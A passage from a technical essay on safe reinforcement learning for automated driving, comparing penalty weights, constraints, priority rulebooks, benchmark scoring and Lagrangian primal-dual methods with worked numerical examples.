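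*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces the example. The designer wants the machine to spend no more than 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. The machine first goes to one of two places with equal probability. In one, it has no choice of action and spends 20% of its time in bad states. In the other, it chooses between a cautious action that earns 10 dollars per step and a bold one that earns 20 dollars per step but leads to bad states 10% of the time.

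A machine that started at the choice would take the bold action, since 10% is within the limit. But for a machine that started at the beginning, the bold action would bring the average to 15%, halfway between 20% and 10%, which is over the limit. That machine therefore has to be cautious because of bad luck it has already avoided.

Chong and colleagues reply that Bellman's principle still holds in a modified form. The machine has used part of its allowance by risking the bad branch, so its limit at the choice is 5% (the average of 20% and 5% is 12.5%). The cautious action is optimal under that limit. They suspect that this wouldn't satisfy Haviv, and their next example shows why.

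In that example, a person wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time, on average, and has a one in a thousand chance of winning the lottery. If they don't win, they live modestly and are broke 20% of the time. Being broke forever after a win would raise the average only to about 20.1%, still within the limit, so the best policy is to squander the winnings.

For a car this is worrying. A situation that comes up once in a million trips has almost no effect on the average, so a limit on the average barely restricts what the car does in it. A penalty weight charges the same for a collision however unlikely the situation was. (The learner still has to meet the situation often enough to learn from it, which is the difficulty that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised.)

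Haviv preferred to apply the limit to every run instead of to the average over runs. This stops the lottery winner from squandering the money, but no policy can meet the limit in Haviv's own example, because half of the runs end in the place with 20% bad states. Chong and colleagues therefore recommend limiting only what a decision can affect. With no limit on the place without choices, the machine can take the bold action.

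This is a good answer. Haviv's examples count against limits on an average over situations the car may never be in, but not against a per-step rule, such as a minimum gap to the car ahead, which applies in the same way however the car reached its current situation.

### A price for harm

A designer who sets a limit that allows some harm is also making a trade-off between harm and progress. Someone who sets the junction limit at 4 collisions per 10,000 crossings instead of 1 has decided that the extra progress is worth three more collisions per 10,000 crossings, even if they never work out how much progress would justify one collision. Supporters of a reward term say it is better to choose this trade-off deliberately.

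Transport departments weigh road safety against cost using the *value of a statistical life*, which they commonly base on what people will pay, or give up in wages, for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay 132 dollars to reduce that risk by one in 100,000, together they would pay 13.2 million dollars to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that value for 2023. By that measure, a crash barrier that costs 20 million dollars is worth building if it will prevent two deaths, but not if it will prevent only one.

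Using the same penalty weight everywhere also prevents more harm for the same loss of progress. Suppose a company sets separate collision limits for motorways and town streets. Avoiding the last collision reduces progress by 2,000 points on motorways and by 200 in towns. If the company allows one more collision on motorways, it gains 2,000 points, enough to avoid about ten in towns. Total collisions fall by about nine with no loss of progress. A single penalty weight makes this adjustment automatically, but with two limits somebody has to notice the difference.

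A weight on collisions also rewards the car for being safer than the limit requires. Suppose a fifth policy for the junction, a courteous one, earns 7.99 points per crossing and causes 1 collision in 10,000 crossings, while the ordinary policy earns 8 points and causes 4. Under a limit of 4 collisions per 10,000 crossings, the constrained optimum is still the ordinary policy, which over that many crossings earns 100 more points of progress but causes three more collisions. With a weight of 1,000, the courteous policy scores 7.89 and the ordinary one 7.6, and the courteous policy scores higher at any weight above about 33. A weight can also rank the policies when all of them break the limit.

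Supporters of constraints can fix the missing credit by keeping a collision penalty in the task reward as well as setting a limit, as Lian and colleagues did at the CARLA junction. Their more serious objection is about who bears the risk. The value of a statistical life comes largely from people's decisions about their own safety, but a car that trades collisions for progress may save its passenger a minute by endangering a cyclist who never agreed to it. Any limit above zero also allows this, so the objection is about how much risk the company may impose on others, and choosing between the methods doesn't settle that.

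### When a large enough penalty is exact

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that in some problems a finite penalty gives exactly the same policies as a limit of zero. So a limit of zero doesn't always avoid the pricing argument, even though it allows no harm.

The argument for keeping safety in the reward depends on distinguishing failure from the point at which failure becomes unavoidable. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from a wall, hasn't crashed yet. But if it can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop, so it will crash unless it can steer away. A state is *doomed* if every policy leads from it to failure. The remaining states, from which some policy can avoid failure forever, make up the *viability kernel*.

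The penalty has to make leaving the kernel worse than staying in it. A doomed machine may collect some reward before it fails, and discounting makes the penalty count for less the further away the failure is. If T is the largest number of steps that a doomed machine can last, any penalty above the following value is enough:

p* = [ r_doomed × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (r_leave − r_stay) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T

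r_doomed is the highest reward per step in a doomed state. r_leave is the highest reward for an action that doesn't keep the machine in the kernel, and r_stay is the lowest reward for one that does. V_min is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any starting point in the kernel. Dividing by γ^T makes up for the discounting.

In one example, every reward lies between 0 and 1, the worst safe return is 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. If a machine that can no longer avoid failure always fails within 10 steps, a penalty of 23 is enough. If failure can take up to 50 steps, the formula gives about 2,150. These figures are upper bounds on the penalty needed, so a smaller one may work. The designer doesn't have to find the exact threshold, because every penalty above it gives the same optimal policies, which are safe and earn as much as any safe policy can. In practice, a very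 large penalty can still cause numerical trouble or discourage the learner from exploring.

The task reward also affects how large the penalty for failure must be. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simple satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for reaching a stable orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded it for being near the right height, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be at least 111, because a satellite that was going to fail could still collect reward as it passed through that height. When they subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, the penalty had to be at least 136, because with a smaller penalty some safe manoeuvres would lose more reward than failing.

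The proof requires that the reward is bounded, that the machine starts where failure is avoidable, that a machine that can no longer avoid failure fails within a known time, and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The last condition removes the problem of the one-in-a-billion accident, because a policy that leaves the kernel is certain to fail. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to random disturbances if the machine can start in a state from which it can avoid failure whatever happens. On a road, that would require assumptions about other drivers, like the maximum braking rate in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. If no such states exist, they expect penalties to make the policy worse at its task, and they suggest limiting the risk instead.

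The result also fails when the limit allows some risk. In one example, the best policy takes a risky action exactly 10% of the time. The learner always takes the risk if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the risk gives the same score, so the penalty doesn't lead the learner to choose 10%.

Many popular learning algorithms add a bonus for varied actions to keep the learner exploring. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty then enforces the safety constraint exactly, because the policy gives every action some probability, even unsafe ones. A larger penalty can make the probability of unsafe actions as small as the designer likes. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action in each state is the same as in the constrained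 problem, so an engineer can deploy a controller that always takes that action.

The bonus also had a safety benefit, because it favours states in which many safe actions remain. In a simulated walk past a cliff, the most likely path moved further from the edge as the bonus increased, although it took longer to reach the goal. In tests, controllers trained with the bonus coped better when random disturbances altered their actions. A hard constraint against falling wouldn't by itself produce this margin, because a path right along the edge also satisfies it.

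All of these proofs assume that the learner can store a separate value for every state. A neural network can't do this, because changing its estimate for a doomed state also changes its estimates for safe ones. Massiani and colleagues left open whether a finite penalty is enough for a neural network, which learned driving policies usually use.

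## The case for ranking objectives in order of priority

A penalty weight allows a large enough gain in comfort or progress to outweigh a collision, and a limit above zero permits some collisions. Some engineers reject both and prefer a *priority ordering* with safety first, so that comfort and progress matter only when choosing between equally safe options. This is also called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only among words that share the first.

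A designer who takes this position rejects continuity, the axiom that requires accepting some tiny risk of a crash in return for a punctual trip. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity, can still be represented as maximising an expected score. The score is a list of numbers, and the first number on which two lists differ decides between them. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extended this result to sequences of decisions. They also found that two numbers are enough under a simple condition they call Safety First. It requires an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative.

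Ranking objectives in order of priority satisfies the independence axiom, so the coin flip that reversed the constrained preference in Bowling and colleagues' example does not reverse the preference here. Option A has the higher expected safety score both without the coin (0 against −1) and with it (0.5 against 0), so a machine that ranks safety first picks A in both cases.

### Three ways past a parked van

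Suppose a car has to pass someone unloading a van. The designer has ranked three aims: keep 1.5 metres from the person, stay out of the oncoming lane, and avoid hard braking. The planner has three candidate trajectories, whose numbers are made up for this example.

| Trajectory | Shortfall in clearance | Time in the oncoming lane | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 40 cm | 0 s | 1 m/s² |
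| Swing wide | 1 cm | 3 s | 1 m/s² |
| Brake, then swing wide | 0 cm | 3 s | 7 m/s² |

An exact ordering selects the third trajectory because it has the smallest shortfall in the first column, regardless of the other columns. That choice is reasonable when the alternative is squeezing past, which would reduce the pedestrian's clearance by 40 centimetres to respect a painted line. It is hard to defend when the alternative is swinging wide, which passes one centimetre closer and spares the passengers an emergency stop. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint with a numerical example in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. An exact ordering ranks violations of 3.005 and 100 on two ranked rules above violations of 3.006 and 2, although the difference on the first rule is negligible.

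Exact ties are also rare when the top objective is continuous, so the lower objectives rarely affect the choice. If avoiding collisions ranks first, an exact ordering of the four junction policies selects the parked car, because it is the only one that never hits anything.

The usual remedy is a tolerance at each level. The planner finds the best available value of the top objective, keeps every option within the tolerance of that value, and repeats the process on the remaining options at the next level. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the planner rejects squeezing past. The other two trajectories tie on time in the oncoming lane, so it chooses swinging wide, which is more comfortable. At the junction, with a tolerance of 4 collisions per 10,000 crossings, it chooses the ordinary policy, as it did with a limit of 4. A tolerance is in effect a constraint measured from the best available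 option instead of from zero, so some option always meets it, which isn't true of a fixed limit.

The designer still has to choose the tolerance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives an example with three actions, whose expected violation scores are 0, −0.2 and −1 and whose expected rewards are 10, 15 and 20. Under an exact ordering the agent takes the first action, with a tolerance of 0.5 it takes the second, and with any tolerance above 1 it takes the third. According to *LPPG-RL* (2025), the thresholds in some earlier learning methods depend on the scale of the reward, so setting them takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. Advocates of constraints make much the same criticism of penalty weights.

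### Rulebooks

The best-known priority scheme for automated vehicles comes from the self-driving car company nuTonomy. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A rule for a 45 km/h limit might count the seconds spent above it. A collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as possible. No outcome counts as infeasible, because a car must still choose an option when all of them are bad.

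A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with a ranking that may be incomplete. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. The car therefore breaks the least important rules first.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that comes up behind an obstacle and has four possible paths. Path a stops behind the obstacle. Path b passes it within the lane but too closely, while c and d leave enough room but cross the lane boundary, and d is longer than c. The rule against getting stuck ranks highest and the rule for short paths lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between, unranked against each other. All three paths that get past the obstacle are better than a, and c is better than d, but the rulebook doesn't determine whether b or c is better. If the designer ranks clearance above lane keeping, c is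 best, and with the opposite ranking b is best.

They leave such gaps on purpose. They think that, after public debate, regulators should set the priorities for safety and liability, and manufacturers can set the rest. Their own software used about 15 rules in a limited operating area. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Designers may combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum, so a rulebook reduces the number of weights but can still contain some.

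One of the rulebook experiments shows how a strict ranking can lead to a faster collision. In the planner's estimate, two vehicles have appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and are approaching at 1 metre per second. The car is moving at 9.5 metres per second and may brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needs nearly 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the planner swerves into the other lane, where the longer path lets the car lose more speed before the impact. When collisions that are the car's own fault rank above the rest, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is driving the wrong way, at a higher speed. A strict ranking would lead to the same choice however much harder the blameless crash was.

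The right order can also depend on the vehicle. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark that ranks groups of rules, notes that an ambulance on duty may put progress above road rules and drive against traffic. Its algorithm starts from a default ranking and swaps the priorities of groups to better match people's judgments of sample trajectories.

### Turning a ranking into one number

Following a ranking exactly means solving one optimisation problem per level, each with the results of the higher levels as added constraints. A car that has to replan several times a second may not have time for that. Later work has mostly tried to encode the ranking in a single score.

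Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, start with rules that a trajectory either satisfies or breaks. With N rules there are 2^N combinations, and a simple planner might have to try them all. They give each trajectory this reward instead:

R = Σ [ a^(N−i+1) × s_i + ρ_i / N ], summed over the rules i = 1 to N

Rule 1 is the most important. s_i is 1 if the trajectory satisfies rule i and 0 otherwise, ρ_i is the scaled margin by which it satisfies or breaks the rule, and a is slightly more than 2. With three rules and a = 2.01, the first rule is worth about 8.1 points, the second 4.0 and the third 2.0, so satisfying the first alone beats satisfying the other two. The margins only break ties. The planner scores 7,776 rough candidate motions, picks the one with the highest reward, and refines it using a smoothed version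 of the reward. In simulation it produced plans 7 to 10 times a second.

The drawback of this method is that it treats small and large breaches of a rule as equal. If braking first were impossible at the parked van, both remaining trajectories would break the clearance rule. The method would then rank squeezing past higher because it stays in its lane, even though it passes 39 centimetres closer to the person.

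Halder and colleagues instead grade violations by severity. Their planner sorts each violation into intervals, so speeding by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count the same, and speeding by 10 km/h as much worse. It then joins the interval numbers in binary to form a single score and chooses the trajectory with the lowest score. In their example of a broken-down vehicle, a collision adds 32 points, each interval of lost progress adds 4, and each interval of straying from the lane adds 1. Lost progress and straying from the lane together always add fewer than 32 points. A trajectory that overtakes and returns to its lane scores 5, one that stays in its lane and makes little progress scores 20, and one that collides scores 48.

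The intervals act as tolerances with fixed edges, and they can reverse the exact ranking. In the same example, the exact ordering ranks the trajectory with slightly more progress higher, while the interval version counts both trajectories as equal on progress and ranks the one that strays less from the lane higher. In 10,000 simulated problems, narrower intervals brought the results closer to the exact ordering, which is an advantage only if the designer wants that ordering.

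A single score of this kind preserves the ranking only while the planner treats the outcome of each trajectory as known. If the planner averaged scores over uncertain futures, a 10% chance of a collision would add 3.2 points, less than the penalty for one interval of lost progress, so the planner could again trade safety for progress. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes.

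Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, give up strict priority for faster computation. Their controller, built at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, squares the size of each breach and multiplies it by 100 million for safety, 100,000 for traffic regulations, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. They call this a priority bias because a large enough gain at a lower level can still outweigh a small breach at a higher one. The controller also records how far it breaks each rule at every step, so that engineers can check afterwards.

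In a test on 150 recorded traffic scenes, the version with spaced weights complied with 16 safety and regulatory rules an average of 0.04 percentage points less often than a replay of the human driver. The gap was 0.91 points with all four weights set to 10,000 and 1.03 with all four at 100 million, so the improvement came from spacing the weights out rather than raising them. These differences are small, though, and some results were worse than the average. The version with spaced weights was 2.9 points worse than the human at keeping off surfaces where cars can't drive.

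### What a single reward cannot rank

All of these planners compare whole trajectories. A reinforcement learner normally adds up a *Markov reward*, a number that depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that a single reward of this kind can express a goal that combines several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards can also express it.

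Skalse and Abate show that no single Markovian reward function can express a priority ordering over several rewards if at least two of them are neither trivial, equivalent nor opposite. A reward is trivial if every policy earns the same return from it. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies alike, and opposite if they rank them in reverse. The same limit applies to three other goals: maximising one reward once another has reached a threshold, maximising the lowest of several returns, and meeting as many thresholds as possible. Each has exceptions in which the extra rewards or thresholds make no real difference.

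A weighted sum of objectives can't guarantee that safety takes priority over comfort, for the same reason that rare accidents barely affect an expected return. At any finite weight on collisions, a more comfortable policy scores higher than a safer one if the difference in collisions is small enough.

The result depends on Skalse and Abate's strict definition, which counts a goal as expressed only if the reward puts all policies in the right order. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy the best, some Markov reward would do so for any policy that is fixed over time and doesn't randomise. They prefer the stricter test because training on complex tasks rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the flawed ones correctly. Their theorem is therefore compatible with Massiani and colleagues' proof that a large enough penalty can give the same best policies as a limit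 of zero. It also doesn't rule out the scores of Veer's and Halder's teams, which sort complete trajectories into a finite number of grades.

A learner can follow a ranking if it keeps the training signal for each objective separate. *LexiSafe* (2026) trains on recorded data in phases, for example first to reduce crashes, then to reduce speeding, and only then to earn reward. In a driving simulator, it met whichever of the two safety objectives the designer had ranked first before it improved anything else.

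### A learned driver inside fixed conditions

In the 2016 design by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a learned component produces Desires, and a planner carries them out subject to hard constraints. This puts safety first without requiring the learned component to rank objectives.

They demonstrated it on a double merge, where vehicles enter a shared stretch of road from both sides and many have to cross to the other side before it ends. The planner turns each Desire into a cost. For a vehicle that the learned part has marked "give way", for example, the cost is

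max(0, t_other − t_own + 0.5)

where t_other and t_own are the times in seconds at which the other vehicle and the car reach the point where their paths cross. The cost is zero if the car arrives at least half a second later.

These costs only decide between paths that meet the hard conditions. Every path the planner accepts therefore stays on the road and clear of other vehicles' predicted positions, however poor the learned part is. If the learned part favours going ahead of a lorry that isn't going to yield, the planner discards the paths that would hit it, and the car loses time. Engineers can also retrain the learned part without changing the hard conditions.

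On the road, the guarantee depends on the sensors detecting the other vehicles, those vehicles moving roughly as predicted, and at least one acceptable path existing. The planner also checks only the next second. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example, cars approach the merge at 16 metres per second. A car at that speed covers 16 metres in the second that the planner checks, but it needs about 26 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Its path could therefore be clear for that second when it is already too late to stop for a stationary car just beyond. The same researchers' 2017 safe-distance rule closes this gap.

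### Scores that multiply safety and average the rest

Benchmarks for driving planners use a similar mixture. nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives with a simulator, and its successor NAVSIM both take a weighted average of qualities such as progress and comfort, then multiply it by factors that fall to zero for serious violations. In NAVSIM, a planner proposes a path for the next four seconds, and the simulator drives the car along it while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) sets out the formula of the current version:

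score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

The four factors in front measure whether the vehicle avoids causing a collision, stays on the drivable area, drives in the right direction and obeys traffic lights. In the average, EP is progress relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve, TTC checks that no collision is imminent, LK measures lane keeping, and HC and EC both measure smoothness. All of them lie between 0 and 1.

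Suppose a car commits none of the four violations and makes 80% of the possible progress. It passes the imminent-collision check, the lane-keeping check and one of the two smoothness tests, but fails the other. Its score is (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 16 = 0.8125, or about 81 out of 100. If it had caused a collision with another vehicle, its score would be zero, and no amount of progress or comfort could raise it. The benchmark does not penalize the planner for breaking a rule that the recorded human driver also broke.

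Collisions with static objects carry a softer penalty, as *MORE* (2026) points out, so this isn't a strict priority ordering. If that penalty halves the score, an otherwise perfect path that hits a bollard gets 50 points and outscores a collision-free path that gets 45.

Averaging over many scenes weakens the priority further. Suppose one planner never collides and averages 85 points, while another scores zero in the 2% of scenes where it causes a collision and averages 90 in the rest. The second planner ranks higher, with an overall average of 88.2. This matters more now that such scores are moving from testing into training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* describes CaRL, a learner rewarded mainly for completing its route, with multiplicative penalties for some violations. It also describes a reward model that supplies a predicted NAVSIM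 score as the training reward. Training to maximise the average of such a score would also favour the second planner.

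## Whether a reward weight can reproduce a constraint

In the junction example with four made-up policies, a limit of 4 collisions per 10,000 crossings selects the ordinary policy, and so does any penalty weight between 625 and about 6,670. But some limits have no matching weight, as an example with three driving styles shows, so the choice between the two formulations is more than a matter of convenience.

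### Three driving styles

Suppose a car can drive in a cautious, a middle or a bold style. The styles differ in average trip time and in how often the car has a near-conflict, where someone must brake or swerve hard to avoid a crash. The designer wants the shortest average trip time with at most 5 near-conflicts per 1,000 trips. In the weighted version, the car instead minimises a score equal to the average trip time in seconds plus a weight w times the number of near-conflicts per 1,000 trips.

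| Style | Average trip | Near-conflicts per 1,000 trips | Score at w = 5 | Score at w = 60/7 | Score at w = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 360 s | 1 | 365 | 368.6 | 372 |
| Middle | 335 s | 5 | 360 | 377.9 | 395 |
| Bold | 300 s | 8 | 340 | 368.6 | 396 |

Of the three styles, the middle one is the fastest that stays within the limit, but no weight w selects it. It takes 35 seconds longer than the bold style and avoids 3 near-conflicts, so it beats the bold style only if w is above 35/3, or about 11.7. It is 25 seconds faster than the cautious style but causes 4 more near-conflicts, so it beats the cautious style only if w is below 6.25. No weight meets both conditions. The bold style wins at every weight below 60/7 (about 8.57), and the cautious style wins at every weight above that.

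A car that may mix styles can do better than one that always uses the middle style. If it drives boldly on a randomly chosen 4/7 of its trips and cautiously on the rest, it has (4 × 8 + 3 × 1) / 7 = 5 near-conflicts per 1,000 trips, the same as in the middle style. Its average trip takes (4 × 300 + 3 × 360) / 7 = 325.7 seconds, which is 9.3 seconds less than in the middle style.

This mixture solves the constrained problem, but the weight alone doesn't determine it either. At w = 60/7, the bold style, the cautious style, and every mixture of them have the same score. A learner with that weight could therefore end up driving boldly all the time, with 8 near-conflicts, instead of using the mixture that just meets the limit.

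The weight does show how much extra travel time it takes to avoid one near-conflict. Tightening the limit from 5 near-conflicts to 4 means switching one trip in seven from bold to cautious, or about 143 trips in every 1,000. Each of those trips takes 60 seconds longer, so avoiding one near-conflict adds about 8,571 seconds of travel, or nearly two hours and 23 minutes. A designer can use that figure to decide whether the limit is worth the extra time.

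In *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016) give a similar example of a driver who tosses a coin to choose between two paths. They also planned routes past obstacles on a grid, allowing at most a 2% chance of hitting one. The best single plan that met this limit had an expected length of 130.8 and a 0.64% risk. Choosing randomly between that plan (17% of the time) and a shorter one with a 2.28% risk reduced the expected length to 104.2, at a risk of exactly 2%.

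The saving is large, but on 83% of its runs the vehicle takes a route that breaks the limit. Every bold trip in the three-styles example also breaks the limit. Once the car randomly picks a style, anyone in its way faces the risk of that style, not the average risk.

### Convexity and duality

Each style can be plotted as a point, with near-conflicts on the horizontal axis and trip time on the vertical axis. Points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and w sets its slope. Minimising the score means lowering this line as far as possible while it still touches an available point. The middle style lies above the straight line between the other two, so the lowered line always touches one of them rather than the middle style.

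Randomising between two policies makes every point on the line between them attainable. The set of attainable combinations of time and near-conflicts is then *convex*, meaning the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The middle style no longer sits in a dent in the boundary, and is worse than the mixture below it.

The car can randomise during the trip instead of tossing a coin at the start. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári shows how to do this using the frequencies with which the car visits each state and takes each action there. The probability of braking in a state is the frequency of braking there divided by the frequency of visiting that state. A policy built from these probabilities has the same expected return and costs as the original mixture. In a problem with finitely many states and n constraints, some optimal policy randomises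 in at most n states. Ono and colleagues prove that in continuous problems with n constraints, the controller needs to mix at most n + 1 policies.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that if the attainable set is convex, every weakly Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some weighted sum of the objectives. A policy is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other policy does strictly better on every objective at once. The 4/7 mixture meets this condition, and it is optimal when the weight is 60/7.

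*Lagrangian duality* expresses the same fact as an equation between two numbers. For any weight w of zero or more, let

D(w) = the smallest value, over all policies, of: trip time + w × (near-conflicts − 5)

For a policy within the limit, the second term is zero or negative, so D(w) cannot exceed the shortest trip time the limit allows. D(w) is 315 seconds at w = 5 (from the bold style) and 312 seconds at w = 12 (from the cautious one). It is highest at w = 60/7, where its value of 325.7 seconds equals the trip time of the best mixture. *Strong duality* holds when the highest value of D equals the constrained optimum, as it does here.

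If the car cannot mix styles, its best time within the limit is 335 seconds, while the maximum of D is still 325.7 seconds. The 9.3-second difference is the *duality gap*. Ono and colleagues prove that the gain from randomising always equals this gap.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) established strong duality for constrained reinforcement learning, even though the return is not a convex function of the policy. The usual condition is that some policy is *strictly feasible*, meaning that it stays below every limit by some margin. The cautious style meets this condition with a margin of 4 near-conflicts.

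The margin also caps the Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight at which D peaks. D(w) can't exceed 360 − 4w, the cautious style's value, and its peak equals the constrained optimum, which can't be below 300 seconds. So the multiplier is at most (360 − 300)/4 = 15. This cap rises without bound as the margin shrinks towards zero, which becomes a practical problem when the constraints are barely achievable or can't be met at all.

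### The right weight and the wrong policy

Strong duality means that a constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, but it doesn't necessarily give an engineer a policy that solves the constrained problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a monitoring problem in which a robot moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

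The solution is to choose between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step, which leads to a third of the time in each place. Now try to get this behaviour from a weighted reward, with 1 point for each step at the base, λ₁ points for a step in the first region and λ₂ for a step in the second:

- If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the base as often as it can, which is every second step. Even if it shares the remaining time equally, each region gets only a quarter.
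- If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot goes to that region and never leaves.
- If both weights equal 1, every step earns one point wherever the robot is, so every policy has the same score.

The optimal multipliers are 1 and 1. They are the correct weights, and they give the learner no information about what to do.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every solution of the constrained problem is also among the best policies for the weighted reward at the optimal multiplier. The converse fails because policies that don't solve the constrained problem may have the same weighted score. They expect such ties to be common because an ordinary MDP always has at least one optimal policy that doesn't randomise. When the constrained problem can only be solved by randomising, that policy doesn't solve it but must have the same weighted score as the policies that do.

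Szepesvári calls overlooking these ties the "scalarization fallacy" and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy wins equally often, including always playing rock. But an opponent who could adjust would soon beat a player who always plays rock, and only random play leaves nothing to exploit. The multiplier is like the opponent, so the solution has to be a best response to the multiplier and also leave no reason to change it.

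A designer can also use rewards that aren't weighted sums. Skalse and Abate pointed out that for any fixed, non-random policy, there is a Markov reward that makes it the best one, so some reward would make the car choose the middle style. But writing that reward requires knowing beforehand that the middle style is the answer. No Markov reward can make a policy the only best one if that policy has to randomise.

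### How the Lagrangian method searches for the weight

Engineers seldom know the multiplier in advance, so they adjust it during training. The *Lagrangian method* (many papers call it a primal-dual method) repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy on the task reward minus the current multiplier times the cost.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
3. Raise the multiplier if the cost is above the limit, or lower it if the cost is below, but never to less than zero.
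4. Go back to the first step with the new multiplier.

The usual rule for the third step is:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − limit))

where λ is the multiplier and η is a step size that the engineer chooses.

Suppose the multiplier λ starts at 0 in the three-styles example, η is 1, and each round of training finds the best style for the current λ. After two bold rounds λ reaches 6, and then the following seven rounds repeat forever.

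| Multiplier | Best style | Near-conflicts per 1,000 trips | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Bold | 8 | +3 |
| 9 | Cautious | 1 | −4 |
| 5 | Bold | 8 | +3 |
| 8 | Bold | 8 | +3 |
| 11 | Cautious | 1 | −4 |
| 7 | Bold | 8 | +3 |
| 10 | Cautious | 1 | −4 |

Four of the seven rounds are bold, the same share as in the best mixture. Averaged over the cycle, the car has 5 near-conflicts per 1,000 trips and takes 325.7 seconds, so the method solves the problem on average, but no single round does. If training stops on a bold round, the car has 60% more near-conflicts than the limit allows. If it stops on a cautious round, the car is 34 seconds slower than it needs to be. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 8.57, but the car still switches between bold and cautious driving.

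*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that theoretical guarantees for the method typically cover only the average over all rounds. Using that average would require storing every intermediate policy and picking one at random each time. In practice, engineers deploy the last policy, but any single policy may break the limit badly.

Averaging the networks' parameters does not solve this problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to an average of policies, not of parameters, and that it is hard to find one set of parameters that behaves like the average policy.

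### Which should move faster

Real learners change the policy a little at a time rather than finding the best one in every round, so the outcome depends on whether the policy or the multiplier changes faster.

Suppose the learner adjusts only the probability of driving boldly. If the multiplier changes slowly, the policy reaches "always bold" before the multiplier rises past 8.57 and "always cautious" before it falls back below 8.57, which produces the cycle in the table. If the multiplier changes much faster than the policy, a probability slightly above 4/7 pushes the multiplier past 8.57 almost at once, which lowers the probability. A probability slightly below 4/7 has the opposite effect, so the policy settles near 4/7.

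Szepesvári tested both arrangements on a problem with one state and two actions, where the best policy takes each action half the time. Only the quantity with the slower updates converged. The policy approached an even split when it was updated more slowly than the multiplier, but kept swinging between the two pure actions when the multiplier was slower.

He was surprised that nearly all the papers of this kind he knew in 2020 used the slow multiplier. One likely reason is that a slow multiplier lets researchers reuse existing learning algorithms and simplifies the analysis. His own arrangement isn't a complete answer either, because it oscillated and converged slowly even in this tiny example, and he hadn't seen a full proof that it works.

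Lu and colleagues instead add a bonus for randomness to the objective. They measure randomness by the policy's *entropy*, which rises as the policy spreads its choices more evenly. Each multiplier then has exactly one best policy, which shifts gradually as the multiplier changes. In the three-styles example, with a bonus of 2 seconds per unit of entropy and a multiplier of about 8.49, the best policy is to drive boldly on 57% of trips, cautiously on nearly 43%, and in the middle style on about half a percent. This policy meets the limit exactly and averages 325.76 seconds, less than 0.05 seconds above the true optimum.

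In Massiani and colleagues' work, no finite penalty could enforce a limit of zero exactly when the reward included the same kind of bonus. The bonus helps here because the limit permits some risk and the best policy has to randomise anyway.

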